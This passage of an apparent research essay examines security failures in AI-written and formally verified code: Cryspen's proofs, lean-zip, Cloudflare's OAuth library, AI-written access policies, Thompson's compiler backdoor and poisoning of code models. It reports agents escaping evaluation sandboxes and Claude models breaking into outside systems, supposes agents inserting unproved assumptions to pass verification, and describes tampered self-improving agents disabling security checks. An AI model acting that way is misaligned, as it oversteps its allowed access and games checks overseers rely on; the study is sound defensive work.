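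According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen also closed the fixes Symbolic Software had proposed, blocked its account, and merged the same fixes four days later under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. In its reply, Cryspen mentioned only two of the six vulnerabilities then public and left out the repeating nonces. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ greatly in how clearly they document the limits of their proofs and in whether they run the proofs automatically.

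### Gaps in the translation from Rust

For its newer algorithms, Cryspen writes ordinary Rust code and uses hax to translate it into F*. The proof is about the translation, so it covers the running program only if the two behave alike. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five small programs to show that the two may behave differently. Each passes its functional tests, and hax translates it without a warning.

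Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* explains three of the gaps:

- **Unproved assumptions.** A programmer can tell F* to assume a statement. In one example, the code sets a bit that it should clear and then assumes that the bit is clear. This contradiction makes F* accept every later claim in that function.
- **Loops without a stated end.** F* needs a number that falls on each pass, so that it knows a loop will finish. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax uses zero every time. F* would then have to prove that 0 is less than 0, which is impossible, so it can't prove anything about the loop's result.
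- **Operations without a definition.** The proof library names the operation that rotates the bits of a number but doesn't define what it does. F* therefore can't tell a rotation by 16 places from one by 15, and the second would weaken a cipher.

The loop problem affects ML-DSA, which keeps generating candidate signatures until one reveals nothing about the private key. If a program returned unsafe candidates, an attacker might recover the key from about 1,000 of them.

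Kobeissi wrote these programs as demonstrations, so they aren't further failures in released software. F* fully verified only three of the five, because the two with loops ran into an unrelated limitation. He accepts that hax works as intended for simple code with fixed loops, and says a one-line change would correct its default for the other kind of code. The unproved assumptions are the most worrying gap for AI-written proofs, because an agent whose only goal is to get F* to accept its work could add one. A reviewer would have to search for them, much as Lean users list the axioms behind a theorem.

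### Who wrote the faulty parts

According to the project history, Bhargavan added the first two specification errors on August 12, 2024, in the first version of the file, and another Cryspen developer added the false claim on March 25, 2025. Bhargavan admits to the faulty hashing substitute. He also says that researchers and PhD students wrote HACL* over many years, and in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* he estimates that each verified component for secure web connections takes "many PhD student-years".

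A person credited with a change may still have used a coding assistant, and the authorship of the hpke-rs faults is less clear. But AI agents were still poor at this sort of work in July 2025, according to Category Labs, which does similar proofs. So the libcrux case is best treated as a baseline for human error. Experts wrote wrong specifications, copied numbers between similar functions and left proofs unchecked, all without a shared AI model. To show that AI makes this worse, researchers would need to find more such errors in comparable AI-written libraries.

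### The compression library that Claude wrote

The nearest AI-written counterpart is lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of the compression library zlib. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing (running it on huge numbers of altered inputs). The article quotes the same theorem as de Moura's account, so both describe the same library. Slides from Lean (2026) show a later version that lets the caller choose the size limit.

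The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the auditor, another Claude agent, wouldn't know the code had been verified. Claude built 48 hostile files by hand and ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the application code, but it did find two faults in code the proofs didn't cover.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Lean's developers built the runtime themselves over many years, so a person probably wrote the faulty line.

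The other fault was in the AI-written part, in the code that opens ZIP archives. The agents had proved no theorems about this code. It accepted a file's stated size without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size first.

Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, so the absence of such errors is weaker evidence for the proofs than it appears. The main theorem covers only data that the library has compressed itself, not a malformed file from a fraudster. The fuzzers also looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed incorrect output. But fuzzers contain no model and detect crashes regardless of what Claude expected, so this audit was more independent of the author than a second Claude session's opinion would have been.

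Verified code written by people has failed in similar places. The blogger cites a 2011 study of the C compiler CompCert, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization steps.

These cases give a rough idea of s, the fraction of a verified gateway's failures that the proof can't prevent. None of the thirteen faults in Cryspen's libraries or the two in lean-zip was in program code that a completed proof covered, which suggests that s is close to 1. But s is measured in harmful requests, and one fault may let through far more of them than another.

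### Bugs that a proof found and Claude missed

The errors in libcrux's specification might suggest replacing proofs with AI reviewers. Category Labs' work on the Monad blockchain offers evidence against this.

Monad's computers accept transactions using account balances that are three blocks old. By the time a transaction runs, its sender may have spent the money for the fee, and the chain halts if the sender can't pay. The design therefore reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees. In July 2025, the company's engineers spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that the sender of every accepted transaction could pay its fee.

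In 2026 the company asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review early versions of the design and code that contained known bugs:

| Bug | Claude's ordinary review | What a formal specification or proof added |
|---|---|---|
| The design protects only the sender's reserve, though a transaction can also empty someone else's account | Missed it, but found another bug | Engineers found it while writing the proof |
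| A change to the size of the reserve takes effect at the wrong time | Found it | Engineers found it during verification |
| The code reads a balance without recording that it depends on it | Missed it repeatedly | Claude found it when asked for a counterexample to the specification |
| A C++ function reads past the end of one array into the next | Missed it despite a hint | The proof about the code exposed it |

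The third bug crashed a computer on Monad's test network. By then the company had proved the design correct, but not the code. Its developers had built two features in separate branches, and because of poor documentation, one team didn't know about a change the other had made. People also wrote the flawed design documents, so these bugs are mostly human errors that an AI reviewer missed.

Claude's discovery of that bug is the most useful result for the shop. When asked for a proof sketch, Claude first gave an invalid one, and it found the bug only when asked to look for a case that violated the specification. The company has also seen agents spend days trying to prove false statements, then find a counterexample almost at once when asked for one. A person who has written a good specification may therefore get much of the benefit of a proof before anyone finishes one.

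Verification had already found three of the four bugs, and Category Labs says a proof would have caught the fourth, so the test favored verification. A fair comparison would also include bugs that Claude found and the proofs missed. In one review, Claude did find a bug in an unrelated function that the company had not verified. Category Labs is recruiting verification engineers, which gives it a reason to promote the method. It concedes that its sample is too small for firm conclusions and that its earlier proofs may be in newer models' training data.

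### Cloudflare's OAuth library

Cloudflare's library for OAuth had no proof and relied on human review of AI-written code. OAuth is a standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another. For example, the shop might let an accounting app read its sales records:

1. The app sends the shop's manager to an approval page, along with the address to which the manager should return.
2. The manager approves.
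3. The server sends a temporary code to that address.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token.

According to Cloudflare, Claude wrote most of the library, and security experts checked every line against the relevant standards. Willison (2025) quotes the library's author as estimating that the work took a few days instead of weeks or months. The library's author thought the task was almost ideal for AI because the standard and the platform were both well known.

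On May 1, 2025, Cloudflare disclosed two vulnerabilities. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025) describes the first. The library failed to check at step 1 that the return address belonged to the app, though it did at step 4. An attacker could trick the manager into opening a link with a different return address. If the server automatically approved apps that the manager had approved before, the attacker could take over the manager's access.

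The second flaw affected PKCE, an extra safeguard in which the app proves at step 4 that it began the process. According to GCVE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), an attacker could make the library skip this check. Cloudflare fixed both flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cloudflare/Workers-Oauth-Provider package* (2025) listed no others as of July 2026, though unreported flaws may remain.

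The missing address check is a well-known mistake in OAuth software. The library's author wrote that he knew the requirement and had thought about it a lot, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code. Reviewing every line probably didn't help much, because the problem was missing code. A reviewer who worked through the standard's requirements and looked for the code that met each one would have been more likely to notice.

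People make the same sort of mistake without AI. Hpke-rs also left out a check that its standard requires, so an attacker could make the secret key predictable. Nobody can tell from the fault alone whether a person or a model was responsible.

### Counting vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Anyone who wants to count the vulnerabilities that AI has introduced therefore has to rely on records of authorship. One method has three steps:

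1. Find the change that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Search the project's history for the change that introduced the faulty lines.
3. Check whether that change names an AI tool, for instance as a co-author or in an "Assisted-by" line.

This works well for the number 1,664 in libcrux, because one dated change introduced it and one person signed it. It works badly for Cloudflare's missing check, since there is no faulty line to trace. The cases in this section also show how much the quality of the evidence varies:

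| Fault | Evidence of authorship | Likely author |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant in libcrux's specification | A signed change from August 2024 | A person |
| Faulty hashing substitute in libcrux | Bhargavan's own statement | A person |
| Memory overflow in Lean's runtime | The developers' account of building Lean | Probably a person |
| Unchecked file size in lean-zip | Accounts of how agents built the library | An AI model |
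| Missing address check in Cloudflare's library | Cloudflare's notes and the author's apology | An AI model and a person together |

The last row could be counted as either an AI mistake or a human one. Cloudflare's documentation credits Claude with most of the code, but the public description of the vulnerability doesn't mention AI and attributes the flaw to the author's forgetfulness, so a researcher who read only vulnerability databases would record a human mistake.

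These gaps can make a count far too low. Suppose AI wrote the faulty code behind 40 of 100 vulnerabilities. If only half of the AI-written changes name a tool, and a quarter of the faults are missing checks that nobody can trace, the method finds only 15 of the 40 (40 × 0.5 × 0.75). Duplicates can make a count too high. GitLab's list includes withdrawn duplicate reports of both Cloudflare flaws, so a program that doesn't exclude them might count four flaws instead of two.

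Even with a correct count, measuring risk would require knowing how much of the comparable code AI wrote and how long people have been searching that code for faults. A 15% share of vulnerabilities would be a poor record if AI wrote 5% of the code and a good one if it wrote half. AI audits have found decades-old bugs in OpenSSL, while most AI-written security code is less than three years old, so many of its faults may not have been found yet.

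Unlike most records of authorship, Cloudflare's project history includes many of the prompts that the developers gave Claude. A researcher could use them to see whether the model was asked for the address check and failed to implement it, or was never asked.

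## Configurations and operators that depend on AI advice

Cloudflare's missing check was a fault in a program, but a gateway without any such faults can still pay a fraudster if its rules are wrong. Suppose the shop's manager tells a model that the refund agent "may handle refunds below 200". The model writes two rules, given here in simplified notation:

1. Permit the refund-agent role to perform `refund:*`.
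2. Forbid `refund:create` if the amount is 200 or more.

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any ending. The manager was thinking only of viewing and creating refunds, but the payment system offers four actions that begin with "refund:".

| Request | What the rules do | What the manager wanted |
|---|---|---|
| View a refund | Permit it | Permit it |
| Create a refund of 199 | Permit it | Permit it |
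| Create a refund of 250 | Refuse it | Refuse it |
| Change the bank account that receives a refund | Permit it | Refuse it |
| Delete the record of a refund | Permit it | Refuse it |

A fraudster who influences the agent can now redirect other customers' refunds to his own account. He can also delete the records the shop uses to calculate a daily total. The theorem about the policy engine still holds, because the first rule permits both requests and no rule forbids them.

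Cloud permissions have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) gives the example of `s3:*`, which grants all 106 actions of AWS's storage service, although most applications need only a few. A wildcard also covers any action the cloud provider adds later, so a policy can become more permissive without anyone editing it.

### Permissions that AI models write

Errors in AI-written permissions often make a rule broader than its author intended. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a model to turn 372 plain-language statements into Rego, a widely used policy language. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results passed every check. That figure is harsh, because a complaint about coding style counted as a failure. The security errors are more informative:

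- For statements that prohibit something, 62.5% of the results didn't enforce the prohibition correctly.
- For statements that depend on who owns a record, 60% of the results left out the ownership condition.
- For statements that depend on a person's or record's status, 44% left out that condition.

In a typical case, a permission for "the assigned nurse" becomes a permission for every nurse, and the policy compiles without a warning. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy reduced these errors by first having the model divide each statement into parts, such as the subject, action and condition, and then checking those parts against a list of allowed terms. This raised the share of fully correct policies to 50.3%, and the share of correct prohibitions from 37.5% to 87.5%. The percentages for the security errors may come from very small groups (62.5% is five out of eight), so they are rough.

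Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, used newer models and 228 real software projects. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote access policies from each project's code, comments and documentation. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 wrote test requests from the same material, each with the answer the policy should give. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the policies were valid in their language, but many still gave unexpected answers:

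| Policy language | Requests on which the policy gave the expected answer |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

The differences probably reflect difficulty, since most OpenFGA decisions depended on one condition at most, while more than a third of those in Cedar and Rego depended on six or more. Some of the tests were also wrong, since human reviewers confirmed between 91.5% and 96.9% of a sample.

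Mostofa and colleagues used different model families for the policies and the tests, but they warn that errors in the two may still be correlated because both came from the same material. Their procedure could also hide some shared errors, because a model rechecked a test only when the test and the policy disagreed.

Developers' own policies were no better as a standard. Depending on the language, between 40.6% and 55.7% of them failed the official validator. Some failures were trivial, though. In one project, adding a single missing file made all four policies valid.

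### Infrastructure code and detection rules

Infrastructure code describes servers, networks and permissions in files that a tool uses to build them. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 infrastructure-coding tasks to 12 model configurations from six suppliers, then ran three security scanners on the results and on 634 templates written by people. In files of similar size, the code from every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource (one item, such as a server or a storage bucket) as the human templates.

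About half of the tasks explicitly asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote logins. Without those tasks, the models' files still had 2.4 to 3.9 times as many findings. A more serious problem is that Shaw's program undercounts the resources in AI-written files in two formats, which inflates their rate. In Terraform, the format it counts most reliably, AI-written files had 4.60 findings per resource and human ones had 2.75. But the AI-written files were about ten times larger, and larger files tend to have fewer findings per resource, so the gap in Terraform would probably be wider if the files were matched by size.

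The human-written templates came from three public collections, some of them meant as reference examples, so they may be better than what most companies write. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found excessive default administrator rights in 84.5% of Terraform projects.

Shaw argues that the narrow range across suppliers points to a shared cause, plausibly the public code on which the models trained. If so, switching suppliers would help little. But two models can have the same rate of findings and make different mistakes. For example, one may leave a storage bucket public while the other leaves it unencrypted. The shop needs to know how often two models make the same mistake on the same task, which a rate per resource doesn't measure.

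When nearly every file fails, pass rates also can't show whether models' mistakes have anything in common. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks. Without security instructions, no file from Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 passed Checkov, a scanner that checks files against a list of good practices. Two models that fail every task will fail the same tasks even if their mistakes are unrelated.

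Detailed instructions that named Checkov's rules raised Claude Opus 4's pass rate to 23.1%, but GPT-5.4's only to 1.4%. Checkov is strict because one failed rule fails the whole file. Trivy, a second scanner that Vargas and colleagues set to look only for more serious problems, passed 92.5% of Claude's files. Both scanners run on fixed rules, so they are a useful second check on a model's work, but only for kinds of faults that someone has already described.

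There is less evidence on firewalls. The closest studies concern intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with a list of attack patterns and raise an alarm when they find a match. In *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), an open model wrote rules for one such system, Suricata, from 1,296 recordings of malware traffic. With the simplest prompt, 86.2% of the rules had valid syntax and 80.9% raised an alarm.

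*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that AI-written rules for detecting malicious email were narrower than human experts' rules, so they caught fewer malicious messages but raised fewer false alarms. This was partly by design, because the AI system worked from one email at a time. The result is still a useful counterexample to the overbroad permissions, although narrowness is riskier in a detection rule because it lets attacks through, whereas a narrow permission blocks some honest requests.

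### Checking a policy with a solver

A program can search for errors like the wildcard by treating the policy as a logical formula. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes Zelkova, a tool that AWS uses in this way for its cloud permissions. Cedar comes with a similar tool. For the shop's policy, the method works like this:

1. Someone states a ceiling, the most that the policy may allow. Here it is that the refund agent may view refunds and create ones below 200.
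2. The tool turns the policy and the ceiling into formulas about an arbitrary request.
3. A solver looks for a request that the policy permits and the ceiling doesn't.
4. If such a request exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample, such as "change the bank account for refund 512". If none exists, the policy stays within the ceiling for every possible request.

The shop can also state a floor, the least that the policy must allow, because a policy that refuses everything would still satisfy the ceiling. The solver then checks that F ⊆ P ⊆ C, where F, P and C are the sets of requests that the floor, the policy and the ceiling allow.

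In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) built a system around this check. A model breaks the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves each one. The system calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions and locks them before a model writes the policy. It then returns every counterexample to that model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the rules.

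On 200 requirements with known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an exactly equivalent policy in 178 cases. The same model did so in 132 cases when it wrote policies directly. Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies were wrong but passed the solver's check, because the floors or ceilings they were checked against misstated what the policy should do. In 17 of these cases, the floor required access that the correct policy refuses.

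In one of the paper's examples of such an error, a musician wants her band to be able to download her new album. If the model records "band member" as a role, members of any band can download it. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect the error, because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

The shop's daily limit is another weak point. When a rule limits how often something happens or how much is spent, AutoCedar's check on each condition confirms only that the condition names a counter and a threshold. It doesn't establish that the counter adds up refunds correctly or treats two purchases without an account as one customer.

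Some checks, such as AWS's analysis of new Cedar policies, look for general faults and need no statement from the shop. A tool called Margrave can list the effects of a policy change, such as the requests that the new version allows and the old one refused. The shop's manager would probably notice "change the bank account" in such a list. But the list helps only if the old policy was sound and someone reads it.

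General tests can also miss most errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added errors to correct policies, and their five tests caught 9.2% of those errors.

### Containment with an open door

In 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems during security evaluations. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left internet access open and that Claude models then broke into the systems of three organizations.

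Anthropic attributes the open access to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, not to a model's configuration advice. The case is therefore evidence that misconfiguration can break containment, but not that AI advice makes this more likely. It also resembles the shop's common-mode failure, because the false belief that the machines were offline affected both the network and the prompt. Because its prompt included the false claim that it had no internet access, Claude mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise.

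Anthropic lists checking every internet connection before an evaluation among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Trying to open an outside page from inside the environment would show whether it had internet access, even if the people or models that chose the settings had made a mistake.

### Skill with and without the assistant

Someone needs the skill to run that test and recognize a strange result. Researchers have begun to measure how relying on AI affects people's skills. In a randomized trial with programmers, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) found that people who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards than those who learned it without one.

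The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, when the centers used AI for some other procedures. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

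The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also describes the evidence as scarce and adds that recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned how much the AI helps.

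Like these doctors, security operators have to notice an unusual sign among many normal ones. But the doctors found an adenoma in about a quarter of their procedures, while an operator may go months without seeing a real attack. Operators get less practice, so they could lose skill faster, or have less skill to lose. The programmers' task is closer to writing a firewall rule or a policy. Neither study measured security work, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

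*Beyond the Syntax* (2026) offers more direct evidence from security experts who examined AI-written intrusion detection rules. They marked 70% of the rules in the simplest scenarios as wrong, and were more confident there than in any other scenario. One expert noticed that a rule used port 22 although the program ran on port 2222. However, the experts were explicitly told to look for faults, unlike an operator who accepts an assistant's suggestions all day. The result also can't show how well the same experts would do after several years of working that way.

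An AI reviewer can't yet replace such experts. *RuleForge* (2026) compares a model's judgment of nine AI-written detection rules with that of human specialists. The model was overconfident about three rules and missed limitations that the specialists found. The sample is tiny, but RuleForge also keeps a final human review before a rule goes into use.

### Advice where there was little skill before

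Supporters of AI advice can reply that most organizations have no security expert whose skills could decline. The shop's staff, for example, may never have written an access policy. Some medical evidence also suggests that AI helps beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI detection performed better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. They studied only six doctors and used existing records instead of running a trial. The two results are compatible, because the same tool may teach beginners what to look for and lead experts to stop looking for it themselves.

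AI advice can leave the shop better protected even if staff become less watchful. In an invented example, staff working without AI write 20% of rules wrongly and later notice half of the mistakes, so 10% of the rules stay wrong. With an assistant, they write only 10% of rules wrongly but notice 40% of the mistakes, so 6% stay wrong. A real estimate would need a trial in which ordinary administrators configure a system with and without an assistant, then look for faults that someone else has planted.

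An average for one shop also doesn't show how many shops could have the same error at once. Suppose that 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of writing the refund wildcard. If they write their rules separately, about ten of them will have it. If they all ask the same assistant and it gives every shop the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is ten either way, but in the second case a fraudster who finds one gateway open will find the other 999 open too. Real assistants vary their answers, so the actual risk falls between these two cases. Given the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found, shops with the same supplier would probably be closer to the second.

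The shop can keep using the assistant and still have an input whose errors differ from the assistant's. Before anyone asks the assistant for a policy, the staff could write down the actions the refund agent needs, which are viewing refunds and creating them. That list would provide most of the ceiling that the solver requires.

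## When the attacker resembles the model that wrote the defense

A written list of permitted actions protects the shop against mistakes that an assistant makes by accident. But a fraudster chooses which requests to send, so he can exploit a flaw that ordinary customers would never reach as often as he likes, and the shop can lose money each time.

### Random failures and directed search

The two-layer formula treats harmful requests as random draws. Let G be the set of harmful requests that the gateway lets through and M the set that the monitor misses. The joint failure rate for random requests is the share that falls in both sets. An attacker who searches for a failure needs only one request in G ∩ M that they can find and send, however small that share is.

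The overflow in Lean's runtime shows how much faster reading the code can be than random testing at finding an input that triggers a bug. Only the 24 largest 64-bit numbers trigger the overflow. A tester who tried a billion random numbers a second would need about 24 years, on average, to hit one of them, while somebody who reads the line that overflows can pick one in a minute.

Even independent layers give limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each of two layers misses 1% of harmful requests, a fraudster who varies his requests at random needs about 10,000 attempts on average. The shop can make this harder by suspending an account after ten blocked requests, which leaves him about a 0.1% chance of success per account. But if he has access to the monitor's model, he can try thousands of requests on his own copy and send only those that pass. Some of these would still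 fail, because his copy would lack the shop's instructions to the monitor.

### How resemblance could hinder or help an attacker

Suppose the fraudster uses a model from the same family as the one that wrote the gateway to look for flaws in it. This model may have the same blind spot as the one that wrote the code. If it interprets "200 a day" as a limit on each refund, it may not flag the policy as wrong or suggest sending ten refunds of 199, although the fraudster may think of that himself.

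A shared blind spot protects the shop less as the number of flaws grows. In this invented example, an unrelated model finds each flaw with probability 0.4 and a related model with probability 0.2, independently of the others:

| Flaws in the gateway | Unrelated model finds at least one | Related model finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% |

The blind spot is therefore worth most after proofs and audits have removed nearly all the flaws.

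Resemblance may give no protection if the model can spot flaws in review that it missed while writing. The models that Blain and Noiseux tested identified 70 of 89 proven flaws when they reviewed their own code. An attacker's search is more like that review than like writing, because the prompt tells the model to look for flaws.

The result doesn't show that such a model could carry out a real attack. The models only had to point out a vulnerability in short programs, all of which were faulty. An attacker has to find the flaw in a large system, often without the source code, and then find a way to reach it. Blain and Noiseux tried to trigger seven selected faults and succeeded with six, while Python's built-in checks blocked the seventh. They also didn't compare related attackers with unrelated ones. The containment failures of 2026 show that models can break into real systems, but they don't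 show that resembling the model that wrote the defense helped.

A model's coding habits may also be predictable. All seven models in the study produced code that reserved memory without checking for overflow. An attacker who suspects that a particular model wrote the gateway could ask that model for a similar program and look for flaws in it, even if the shop keeps its own code secret. The study didn't test how often this would work.

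If the shop has already audited the gateway with the model that wrote it, the remaining flaws are mostly ones that this model tends to miss. Of the errors that Claude missed in Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found more than three times as many as a second Claude review did. An attacker with a different model would then be more dangerous to the shop than one with the same model, which is a good reason to audit with more than one model.

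### Thompson's compiler

The flaws discussed so far were accidental. An attacker who plants a flaw already knows which input triggers it and doesn't have to search for one. The attacker can also make the trigger so rare that tests almost never hit it, and put the flaw where reviewers don't look.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described the classic example. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary, which a computer runs. The compiler is itself a program that somebody has to compile, and its authors had written the C compiler in C. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used this in four steps:

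1. He changed the compiler's source so that, when compiling the Unix login program, it would add a secret password that always worked.
2. He added a second change, so that when compiling a new copy of the compiler, it would insert both changes.
3. He compiled this source and installed the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs was then clean, but anyone who recompiled the compiler with the official binary got the two changes back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code. He added that he could have made the same attack through other tools, such as the program loader or the hardware's microcode.

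Wheeler (2010) recounts in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) shows that the attack can also work through a utility that processes finished programs, rather than a compiler. That attack survived the full process by which a real Linux distribution builds itself.

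The shop's signature library could therefore have source code with no flaws but a binary that accepts any signature on refunds to one account. A person or model reviewing only the source could not find this backdoor.

### Diverse double-compiling

David Wheeler's method uses a second compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler with binary A and published source S.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. This shows that A's output is repeatable, though a compiler like Thompson's would also pass.
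2. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler, B. T generates different machine code, so B isn't identical to A. But if S really is A's source, B does the same job as A.
3. Compile S with B, which gives C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If B does the same job as A, it should turn S into exactly the same binary, so C and A should match. If A contains hidden code that isn't in S, C should lack that code because steps 2 and 3 don't run A, and the comparison should fail. Wheeler demonstrated this on tcc, a small compiler for the C language, with the widely used gcc as T.

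A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source contains a malicious change, both binaries contain it too, although reviewers might find it by reading the source.

The method also depends on T being sufficiently independent of A. T may contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't change the result in the same way as A's would. Wheeler would ideally use a completely separate compiler that was never compiled with any version of A. An older version of A is a weaker choice, because an attacker may have compromised an ancestor of both. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) also warns that Thompson's backdoor may survive if both compilers are compromised.

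It can also help if T is much older than A and unrelated to it, because an attacker is then unlikely to have hidden code in T that targets A. This only works if the tester has an authentic old copy of T, preferably from the original disks.

### A second compiler for AI models

If a model writes a compiler, Wheeler's method can still check it. Someone could use a version of gcc from before AI coding as the trusted compiler, T, if that version can compile the new compiler's source. The check would expose code hidden in the binary, but not a flaw that the model had written into the source.

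Wheeler also warns about an attacker who puts malicious code into one version of the compiler's source and removes it from the next. By then the compiler's binary reproduces the malicious code by itself, and a reviewer who reads only the first and last versions of the source will miss it. He recommends repeating the test for every release, which becomes more important when agents make many changes that no person reads.

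Wheeler's method doesn't work on the model that writes the code. It compares two binaries that should be identical, but two models asked for the same program will normally write different code, and both versions may be correct. A model also has no readable source that defines what it should write. In the Cambridge lecture *Death of Syntax*, Khachaturov (2026) extended Thompson's warning to code "that no one totally created".

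McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes using several models to check each other. Each model writes a program for the same task. The others then calculate how likely they would have been to write it, token by token, where a token is a short piece of text. For a program with n tokens w1, …, wn, model j's score is

L = (1/n) · Σ log Pj(wk | w1, …, wk−1).

McDanel would keep the program with the highest average score from the other models. If one compromised model adds malicious code, the others should assign that code a low probability.

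The proposal, which McDanel didn't test, assumes that the models have different origins and that the malicious part is a fairly large share of the program. Suppose an attacker's change affects five tokens in a 1,000-token program and lowers the logarithm for each by 6. The average falls by only 0.03, which ordinary differences in style could easily hide.

The score also favors whatever most models would write. All seven models in Blain and Noiseux's study tended to leave out the overflow check, so a safe program might score lower than a faulty one. McDanel's method could therefore catch a single unusual model but make a flaw that many models share harder to avoid.

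### Insecure code from compromised models

Experiments show that tampering can make a model write insecure code while it otherwise works normally. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that need to change only a small fraction of the data used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

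*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that manipulated feedback from ordinary users can also have this effect. The manipulation raised the rate at which a model chose an insecure program over a secure one to 53%, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. This is only weak evidence of what the model would write itself, because it was choosing between two options.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, applied Thompson's argument to coding agents that revise their own tools and instructions. The researchers tampered with the practice tasks that three experimental agents used to improve themselves, but not with the underlying models. This alone was enough for the attack to work on two of the agents. Their later versions turned off a standard security check in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks, while versions that had practiced on clean tasks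 never did.

The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's. The third agent's original instructions discouraged changes that suited only the practice tasks, and the researchers had to rewrite them before the attack could succeed. Even then, it worked with one model and failed with two others. One of those two was Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the attack had worked with that model in the other two agents. Several other kinds of flaw spread poorly or not at all.

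AI review did little to stop it. A committee of three AI reviewers approved one agent's harmful changes. In one run, the agent warned that a change was bad for security, but the committee only asked for simpler wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer instructed to veto insecure changes. This reviewer approved the first harmful change because, it said, the agent would otherwise fail its tests, but it objected to the next one. The reviewers had separate prompts, but the tampered tests influenced their judgment as well as the agent's.

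The flaw remained after the agents practiced more on clean tasks and on a general security benchmark, just as Thompson's compiler stayed compromised when rebuilt from clean source. Practice designed around this flaw removed it completely from one agent and partly from the other two. Unlike Thompson's changes, which left no trace in the source, the flaw was in tools and instructions that a person could read. Roesner and Kohno expect that conventional code-checking tools would find it easily.

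Yan and colleagues' scanner, CodeScan, looks for poisoning by checking whether a model keeps producing the same insecure code for different harmless prompts. It was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, but the user has to specify which kinds of vulnerability to look for, so an attacker who chose another kind could avoid detection. Finding the poisoned samples in the training data is also difficult, and *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes it as an open problem.

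These results show what is possible in experiments. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. But it also says that nobody can reliably check for such backdoors, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. *AI Integrity* (2026) judges that current models can't scheme on an attacker's behalf, but may be able to in the near future.

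### Flaws that depend on context without an attacker

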